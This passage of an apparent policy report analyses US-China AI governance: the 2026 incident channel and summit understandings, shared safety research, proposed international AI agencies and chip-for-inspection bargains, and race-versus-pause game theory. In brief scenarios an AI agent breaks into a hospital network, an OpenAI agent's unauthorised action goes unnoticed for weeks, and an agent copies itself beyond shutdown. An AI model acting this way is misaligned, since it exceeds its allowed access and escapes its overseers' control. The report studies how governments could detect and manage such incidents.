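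Defenders can reply that binding rules first need a shared account of the danger, which the Panel can produce cheaply. Including smaller countries early may also make them less willing to host developers avoiding another country's rules. The climate comparison both supports and weakens this reply, because emissions kept rising for decades after governments agreed on the science. AI is also advancing so quickly that a process with one report and one meeting a year may always be describing the previous generation of systems.

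Other critics focus on what Beijing stands to gain. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that becoming the world's norm-setter for AI would be "no small feat". CEIAS expects WAICO to help China mainly by widening its partnerships and building a standing group of countries that support its positions at the UN, and less by shaping principles. China would also benefit if a campaign against technology restrictions led to looser chip controls. The emphasis on sovereignty lets China present itself as a champion of global governance without accepting inspectors.

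China's argument can be right even though it serves China's interests, just as the case for chip controls can be right even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in them. Countries outside the two powers do lack a voice, and many want what China is offering. At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global, and Guterres praised China's open-source models as valuable to the world.

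That offer conflicts with strict limits on frontier AI. China shares AI largely through open models, and once developers release a model's weights, nobody can recall them. This works well for today's models if their dangers are modest. But if a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, giving every country an equal right to download it would defeat the purpose of the safety rules that China also supports. China's official texts call for both open sharing and human control, but they do not specify a level of risk at which the sharing should stop.

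## The case for limited agreements while competition continues

Supporters of limited agreements want Washington and Beijing to set aside a treaty on frontier AI and the argument over who should write global rules. The two governments would agree only on matters where each is worse off without the other's help, such as warning each other when an AI agent runs out of control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, takes roughly this view. According to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), he told CNBC in November that the United States must stay ahead in AI, but that keeping humans involved in major military operations has nothing to do with that competition.

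### What rivals have shared before

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked at why states that distrust each other have still cooperated on strategic technologies. One reason is that some dangers cross borders, so neither state can manage them alone. This is why the United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrencies. Another reason is that cooperation can make a rival's behaviour more predictable. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let members fly unarmed planes over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The United States and Russia both later left that treaty, so even a useful arrangement can fail when relations get bad enough.

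A state with a lead may also share a safety technology because doing so makes the state itself safer. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States benefited even if it got nothing in return. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

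The second condition mattered by the early 1990s, when the locks had become more sophisticated and the Clinton administration declined to share the technology with China for fear of revealing too much about American warheads. AI adds a further complication because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

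### From Geneva to Washington, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They planned further rounds, but none took place before President Biden left office.

Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say they also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems, which seems to overstate the agreement. The White House's account covered only the decision to use the weapons, so an AI system could still analyse radar data or recommend a response. A president with six minutes to act on such a system's warning would have only limited control over that decision.

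Trump and Xi took the subject up again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. The two governments took four months to hold a meeting.

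That meeting was part of the trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that American export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Leaving out export controls is how a limited agreement is supposed to work, since the chip dispute would have used up all the time. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the Chinese commerce ministry considers the September discussion the dialogue's first session, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng.

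The two governments then published separate accounts of what Trump and Xi had agreed. The table below takes the wording of the White House fact sheet from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026), and the Chinese text from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

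| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Scope | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

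The scope is the same apart from one word. The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), but the Chinese list doesn't include this. Bessent himself had called the talks the "US-China AI dialogue" a few days earlier. The disagreement is harmless as long as SI is just the administration's name for AI. It could cause trouble if an official took "SI incident" to cover only the most advanced systems, because a cheap older model that hacked into a power station would then count under one text but not the other. Neither text defines the term it uses or the word "incident".

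The difference over dates is smaller. The fact sheet's "by November" could strictly mean before the month began, and Sputnik translated it that way into Chinese. The Chinese commerce ministry's version was "before the end of November".

China accepted this arrangement although it had long argued for something broader. A foreign reporter asked its foreign ministry whether a channel limited to safety warnings was closer to the American approach. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*. Washington did not have to accept a UN role. Agreements this narrow are easier to reach partly because neither government has to give up its position on broader questions.

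According to Xinhua's text, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". An AI incident that looked like an attack would quickly involve the armed forces, so this memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel.

### The Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November Bessent said he wanted and expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese summary from September had included neither subject.

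Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released its rule on rented chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives another wording from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

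These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision, down to which road a supply truck takes. The second covers major actions but does not specify how much a human must do. The third applies only to launching an operation, so it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had approved the mission. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi had used about nuclear weapons, because it covers an officer who approves a list of targets every ten seconds.

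The exact words matter because, according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that day reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The leaders were therefore willing to sign a statement about war, but it did not include the AI understanding. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", which gives Bessent's account some support, though Trump and Bessent are both on the American side.

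Both armed forces have reasons to want more autonomy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. In September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Liao supports keeping humans in charge but warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to preserve human accountability in the American forces, but Congress has not passed it.

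It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe a conversation about AI between the leaders rather than a working session between officials who know how the systems behave.

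### If an agent disrupts a hospital

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the incident channel to concentrate on cases that badly hurt people or the economy, such as a hospital that has to close because an AI has accidentally attacked its computers. This could happen if an agent being tested by an American company got into the network of a hospital in Chengdu while looking for medical data and locked the staff out of their patient records.

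The hospital would notice within minutes that its records were unavailable, but would probably blame criminals. Chinese investigators might trace the traffic to rented servers in Singapore and then to an American customer. The company would have the agent's logs, which would show what had happened, but it might not be checking them. In the Australian case, OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 30 to tell the Australian government.

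China could therefore know for some time that an attack had come from an American company without knowing that it was an accident. The channel would be most useful during this period, because Beijing could ask Washington whether an American developer was responsible without waiting for Washington to call.

Washington could give a useful answer only if it had the legal power to make its companies provide one. A domestic reporting law would have to specify which developers it covers, what they must report, how soon and to which agency. It would also have to let that agency share the information, including details that a company considers secret, with a foreign government. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of discovery, Australia would have heard on day 57 instead of day 84. To shorten the 54 days before discovery, the law would also have to require companies to monitor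 their agents while the agents work. China would need similar powers over its own developers so that it could answer the United States if the hospital were in Ohio.

Somebody then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough for a call, and the people involved have suggested very different thresholds. If unauthorised access is enough, as the consultant Paul Triolo thinks likely, the American side should call as soon as it learns that the agent is inside the hospital's network. Under Chan's standard, it would call once patients were at risk. Bessent's phrase "national security incidents" might exclude an incident at a single hospital. The Australian breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's, because the agent did little damage.

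A low threshold gives earlier warning, but could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them. A high one might delay the warning until the other government has decided that it is under attack. The governments could use two levels, with a routine written notice for any confirmed break-in and an immediate call when lives are in danger. Neither government has announced such a system. Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what sort of notice each side would give the other.

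The call alone might not convince Beijing, because a government that had attacked the hospital deliberately could also claim that an agent had escaped. Beijing would want evidence. The best evidence is the agent's logs, but sharing them might reveal how the model found a weakness that other hospitals share. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

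Incidents involving openly published models are harder still to report. If a criminal in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American hospital, no developer would have the logs, and Beijing could reasonably deny responsibility. Yet Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models, and he blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks, so Washington might expect a warning that Beijing could not give.

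The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either should do after an alert. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. The September arrangement instead puts the dialogue under two officials who mainly handle trade. The channel also needs officials who are willing to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

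In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as a model. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for a warning and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

### Safety research that rivals can share

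Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in sharing safety work with a rival. Joint research might make AI in general more powerful. It might help the rival more than the country that is ahead. It might reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid, which researchers may need to know to estimate what an AI could do to it. And a dishonest partner might use its access to plant a backdoor.

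They compared four kinds of work against these dangers and found two that suit rivals better than the others.

The first is research on verification, meaning ways to confirm a claim that somebody has made. Knowing how to check how much compute a training run used does not help anyone train a better model. But an inspector who counts chips may also learn how a data centre protects itself, and a partner who helps design the checking equipment could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Developing them jointly also makes each government more likely to trust them, because its own engineers helped with the design.

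The second is writing shared protocols, which are agreed procedures based on what both sides already know. They contain little new science, so they reveal little. One example in the paper is a common definition of an AI incident, along with rules on who should receive what information about it and how large an incident must be before anyone has to report it. The September agreement left these questions open. Engineers from the two countries could draft answers without discussing how any particular model works.

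The two governments could also agree on shared standards for protecting model weights from theft. Both want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and countries have long worked together on encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret. But each government's spies may want the other's weights, and better security would shut them out too. States also often use standards bodies to help their own companies.

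Shared infrastructure and joint model testing are harder. Computing equipment that runs safety experiments can also train a model for use as a weapon. To test whether a model could help build a nuclear or biological weapon, testers need to know what help would be useful, and that knowledge is itself secret. Under Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing models before release, the two sides could probably compare general procedures, such as when a developer should test and who reviews the results. Exchanging test questions or a model's scores would reveal much more. Bucknall and colleagues rate cooperation on testing as harder but do not rule it out.

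Their assessment rests on careful reasoning rather than experiment, because nobody has run a joint American and Chinese government programme on AI safety and measured what leaked.

### Scientists without a mandate

Scientists from the two countries also meet without representing their governments, in what diplomats call track-two talks. They can try out ideas that officials could not raise without seeming to offer a concession. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, includes Andrew Yao's 2024 meeting with Western colleagues in Beijing, which produced the statement on red lines. Participants at a later meeting in Venice recommended joint research on verification. Two contributors to the paper by Bucknall and colleagues work for the Safe AI Forum, which helps to run the series, so the paper's favourable view of verification is not entirely independent.

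Ordinary research ties are more extensive than these meetings. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Joint research gives both countries people who can understand one another in a crisis, but Chinese academics cannot order a Chinese company to stop an AI agent.

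### Near the limit

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, such a close race complicates any talks on cooperation, but dialogue still has some value because it can help both governments understand the risks.

The record mostly fits his view. In the two and a half years after Geneva, the two governments produced one written sentence on nuclear weapons, one spoken understanding on other military uses, and a channel that they have not publicly staffed or defined. In May 2026 they agreed to talk, two years after they had first agreed to keep talking. Nothing they have settled has required either government to train a smaller model, buy fewer chips or let in an inspector.

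People who want a treaty object instead that an incident channel only carries news of harm that has already begun. If an agent had copied itself to thousands of computers and nobody could shut it down, a prompt phone call would not help much. A government could also point to the channel as proof that it was doing something about AI, and put off harder decisions.

Defenders of small steps can point to 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped later arms control agreements. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the two countries can realistically aim, for now, to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts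 suggested an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Such groundwork would also help under a treaty, because inspectors and diplomats would need the same definitions and many of the same staff.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami on 14 and 15 December. After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. In Miami they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, name the offices that will respond to messages on the channel and set a date for a practice alert. None of this would weaken either country's position in the race, so if they cannot do it, McGuire is probably right.

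## Institutions proposed to hold rivals in one regime

Limits on frontier AI would need an institution to set standards, inspect data centres and respond to cheating. Most designs copy an existing body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the organisations that oversee aviation and shipping, or the physics laboratory CERN. The hard part is giving a rival a reason to join, and several designs offer access to advanced chips as an incentive.

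### An inspection agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 declared facilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists its main methods as accounting for declared material, inspecting sites, monitoring them remotely, taking environmental samples and studying satellite images. The agency can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone itself and depends on the consent of the states it inspects.

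Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would spread the technology's benefits and check its safety, monitoring companies and their computing clusters directly. It would grow out of the national AI safety institutes, which would start by testing models and sharing the results. Governments would then turn common practice into standards at their AI summits. Monitoring would begin with light checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised, and visits to data centres would come last. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA had existed for thirteen years before governments settled on its model inspection agreement.

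Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI inspectors because they can look for a material. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, while weapons need about 90 percent, and an inspector can measure the difference. Enrichment also leaves tiny particles on walls and equipment, so a swab can reveal undeclared work. Chips carry no such trace of what they have computed. And unlike reactor fuel, a model's weights are not used up, however often they are run or copied.

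Belfield proposes inspecting AI training, which for now, like uranium enrichment, needs scarce equipment, a large plant and a lot of power. Scher and colleagues would require owners to move their chips to declared sites, because today's chips have too few security features to be supervised elsewhere. The only other option they consider feasible at present is destroying the chips.

The IAEA has missed nuclear activity even though it has a material to look for. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery of Iraq's covert programme in 1991, and later of Iran's nuclear work, depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. An AI agency would probably need their help even more.

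Belfield doubts that China would join, citing the general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of Chinese espionage. He expects an agency made up of American allies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's more inclusive 2025 proposal, under which the United States and China would start negotiating at once and the UN would convene an initial agency by 2028. That suits China's preference for the UN, but Beijing has not offered to admit inspectors, and the Trump administration rejects international control of AI altogether.

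### The non-proliferation bargain

Several proposals would apply the exchange in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to AI. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accepted IAEA inspections.

The NPT kept the United States and the Soviet Union in one regime because they were on the same side of the bargain. Both already had nuclear weapons and kept them, and both wanted few other countries to get them. China stayed out until 1992, when it joined as a recognised nuclear power. An AI treaty that treated China as one of two powers with the technology would follow this precedent. A treaty that required China to give up frontier AI while American companies continued to develop it would not, because the NPT never required a great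 power to give up a technology that its rival kept.

AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that during the Cold War, American and Soviet interests competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries while the two governments signed arms control agreements. Commercial rivalry between the United States and China therefore need not rule out a bargain. But Washington now has leverage it lacked then, because China wants American chips, whereas Moscow did not need American reactors.

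### Chips as the inducement

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA. The paper proposes a regime whose members would hold their own frontier developers to common safety standards. The countries that gained most from AI would share the gains, especially with poorer members. Members would also coordinate to keep dangerous AI away from countries outside the regime, partly by denying them chips and perhaps large amounts of cloud computing.

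The benefits could be cheap access to frontier models, computing power to run them, help with adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a country could take shared chips or model weights and then leave the regime. A service the donor can switch off avoids this problem but leaves the recipient dependent on the donor.

A central organisation would issue the standards, and each government would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe admits that this works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them honestly. A government that builds frontier AI itself, or depends on a favoured company for its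 security, has a reason to be lenient.

O'Keefe would start with America's democratic allies, which together with the United States account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. He leaves China's membership open, but says that if China built an independent chip industry, the regime would be seriously weakened unless it admitted China. The case for admitting China would therefore be strongest once it no longer needed other countries' chips, when offering them would do least to attract it.

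Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would make the exchange a formal rule. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the International AI Agency had not found compliant. Article III of the NPT sets a similar rule for nuclear material. At first, only the countries that control the main chokepoints would have to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

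The agreement would begin with a registry that gave each advanced chip a unique identity. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. Members would then record who was responsible for each chip at every stage, backed by random audits, and later add security features to the chips. They would refuse chips to countries outside the system only after these steps. The rules would cover about one in every 400,000 chips made, so they would not affect most of the electronics trade. Belfield expects the leverage to last because advanced chips soon fall behind newer ones, which makes stockpiling them a poor substitute for steady supply.

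Belfield answers the charge that his agreement would antagonise China by noting that existing controls cut China off from advanced chips, while the agreement would offer a way back. That was a fair reply in September 2024, before BIS opened the way to H200 sales. To win inspections inside China, Washington would now have to offer something better than the H200, such as the B200. China would also have to let an agency it did not help design decide whether it qualified. Belfield accepts that critics could say the agreement unfairly divides the world into countries allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not, as they have said of the NPT.

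Belfield's last proposal would exclude China because of the risk of espionage. The United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier models together in a public-private partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The data centres would be in the United States, whose government would make the main decisions after consulting the others. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else.

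He compares the partnership with a purely private project and one run by the American government alone. He judges the partnership the best of the three for legitimacy, safety, peaceful intentions, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, but the least feasible. China might take some comfort from it, since it would be hard to hide a training run or plan a surprise attack in a project with many partners. The partners could also show China edited risk assessments and perhaps admit inspectors. But China would still face a larger and better-supplied rival, so it is hard to see why it would prefer the partnership to the present competition between companies.

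### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify governments instead of companies. Aviation already works much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. If American regulators decide a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can stop its airlines from operating in the United States. China likewise recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards, so both rivals already belong to a system of this kind.

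To be certified for AI, a country might have to license training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that train with large amounts of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, and each government hopes another will do it. If every member's law already included the bans, they would apply automatically, and any government that wanted to spare the offender would have to make the effort instead. The system would be vulnerable if a major market left, because others might then drop their own bans.

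A Chinese company would answer to Chinese regulators, while an international organisation judged whether those regulators did their job. This protects company secrets and respects sovereignty, so China could accept it more easily than foreign inspectors. But it gives a rival much less assurance, because Washington and Beijing would each have to trust the other to be strict with its own companies, such as OpenAI and Alibaba.

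A larger gap is that the proposal covers only civilian AI. A government could move a forbidden project into its army or intelligence service without losing its certificate. Trager and colleagues accept this because they expect military arms control to be slower and harder, and they hope civilian rules will be practice for it. Covering only civilian AI is sensible for ordinary safety regulation, but it leaves out much of what the United States and China fear about each other.

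Certifiers would also have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty governments studied regulate the same few functions, but in very different ways. Only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition of the models they cover with a numerical trigger. The organisation would therefore have to judge laws largely by their results, as the body that oversees rules against money laundering does. Customs officers would have a harder task, since they could not tell from an imported car part whether an uncertified AI had helped to design it.

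### One laboratory for everyone

CERN began in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for individual European countries. Frontier AI is becoming similarly expensive, which is why the phrase "CERN for AI" is popular. Rivals could work together at CERN because particle physics had little immediate military use. Its founding convention also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so there was little secret research to steal. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

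A frontier model would be valuable to both armies and companies, and a participant could take the weights. Belfield concludes that a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. A laboratory working only on medicine or methods for testing AI would be closer to the original, but it would not limit what either country built at home.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and have cloud companies enforce the ban. They would keep a directory of AI chips and deny chips, designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023) would also have MAGIC prevent others from developing advanced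 AI illegally.

The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose behaviour researchers could predict and limit. It would build something stronger only after proving the current model safe. Staff would undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and would work in separate groups on computers cut off from the internet. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both powers. MAGIC would share its discoveries, such as new medicines, with every member.

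China would gain more from this proposal than from an allied project, since the American companies ahead of it would also have to stop. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that wide participation conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a small group worked on the most sensitive research. Leaving Chinese scientists out of that group would require Beijing to trust others with the world's most powerful technology, while including them would make Washington worry about theft. The proposal sets political feasibility aside, so it does not explain how to choose the group or who would control the finished model.

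Hausenloy and colleagues cite as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry could replace those chemicals with safer ones that did much the same job. MAGIC would still allow specialised AI, but specialised AI is a poorer substitute for general systems, and the military value of general systems would give governments another reason to cheat.

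### Why the Baruch Plan failed

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of an IAEA for AI contrast today's disagreement about AI risks with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. That response did not produce an agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the UN that an international authority own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violation, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

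The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons before settling the controls. It refused to give up its veto, distrusted an authority in which America's friends would have a majority, and did not want foreign inspectors travelling around a closed country. It was also working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out. Historians still argue over how much either government wanted it to succeed.

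The order of the steps was a large part of why the Baruch Plan failed. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had the only bombs. MAGIC avoids part of this problem because all its members would stop large training runs at the same time. But American companies would keep their existing models and most of the world's chips, so China would still have to stop while it was behind. Trading chips for inspections in small steps might work better, because neither side would have to give up much before seeing what the other did.

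### Chips in exchange for inspections

Suppose Washington offered to license 400,000 H200s for four data centres in China, in eight shipments of 50,000. In return, China would admit inspectors from a neutral agency, who would count the chips and check that no training run exceeded an agreed limit. Each shipment would leave only after the inspectors had found the previous one in place. (The numbers are invented.)

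The deal would add about a fifth to China's roughly two million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies would get a legal supply of chips without waiting for Huawei. The United States would earn some revenue and learn where the chips were and roughly what they were used for, which it cannot know about smuggled chips.

Beijing would worry that inspectors might report on its companies' methods and customers, or that the chips contained a hidden off switch. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20. China's own chipmakers would lose orders, and its AI companies might come to depend on a supply that Washington could cut off. Beijing would probably also ask to inspect American data centres. The NPT lets the recognised nuclear powers choose which facilities they open to inspection, and China would not want to accept stricter terms than its rival.

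Washington would worry mainly about substitution. An H200 doing ordinary commercial work in an inspected building would free a Huawei chip for military work in an uninspected one. At the end of the deal, inspectors would be watching only a sixth of China's compute. The United States could ask China to declare the rest, but 400,000 chips seems little to offer in return for a complete inventory of its computing power.

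If China expelled the inspectors after the third shipment, it would keep 150,000 chips. After the eighth, it would keep all 400,000, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week. Small shipments therefore protect Washington well at first but poorly by the end, when Washington could withhold only repairs, software and the next generation of chips. China would know this. Washington would also know that old chips remain useful for years.

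If the data centres were in Malaysia, BIS could make inspection a condition of the licences that its November 2026 rule requires for foreign data centres with large Chinese clients. If a Chinese client refused inspection, Washington could end the licence, leaving the client with neither computing power nor chips. Beijing would run more risk of being cut off than it would with data centres in China, but it would not have to admit inspectors to its territory. This arrangement seems easier to agree on, though inspectors would learn nothing about data centres inside China.

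American law once had a partial model for such a trade. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a scheme in which approved data-centre operators could receive chips without a separate licence for each project. In return, they reported to BIS and accepted restrictions, such as a requirement that the most trusted companies keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The scheme excluded countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Holland & Knight report that BIS abolished it in November 2026.

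Similar terms remain popular for countries that are not rivals. CNAS (2025) recommended building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking America in AI compute. Neither country makes advanced chips, so losing access would hurt them for longer than it would hurt China.

The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Who joins | What draws a rival in | Who inspects | Who enforces | Part played by chips |
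|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | American allies, probably without China | Shared benefits and assurance about others' AI | The agency | Member governments | Inspectors audit the largest clusters |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | American allies first; China left open | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | The central organisation and fellow members | Members, by expulsion | Members deny them to outsiders |
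| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Chip-producing allies, then any country that complies | Access to the most advanced chips | International AI Agency | Exporting countries | Main reward and main penalty |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The United States, its allies and companies; not China | No membership on offer, only reassurance | The partners, perhaps with outside inspectors | Mainly the United States | The project gets the newest first |
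| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | Any country that meets the standard | Access to members' markets | National regulators, whom the organisation assesses | Members, through trade bans | Members can deny them to uncertified countries |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Ideally the United States, China and everyone else | An end to the race and a share of discoveries | Members check one another | Members, through cloud companies and export controls | Members track them and deny them to outsiders |

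## Would rivals gain by keeping an agreement?

There is no world government to force the United States and China to keep a treaty on frontier AI, so each would keep it only if it expected to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Researchers study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In their models, both countries can gain from joint restraint if the danger from AI is great enough. But in many of these models the two could still end up racing, because a country that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

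### One choice, two games

Suppose each country can either pause or race. The table ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American rank first and the Chinese second.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these ranks, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China pauses, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. China faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3.

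Now suppose each country thinks that a system built in a hurry might well escape control, and would rather pause together than win alone. The 3s and 4s swap places, and the other payoffs stay the same. Each country now does best to pause if the other pauses, but it still does best to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

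In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would have to punish cheating, because each side wants to cheat even on a partner it trusts. In a stag hunt, it would mainly have to reassure each side that the other will pause. If the payoff ranks were actual amounts, a country in the stag hunt should pause when it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to pause too. If pausing alone were much worse, say −7 instead of 1, the country would need to be more than 90 percent sure.

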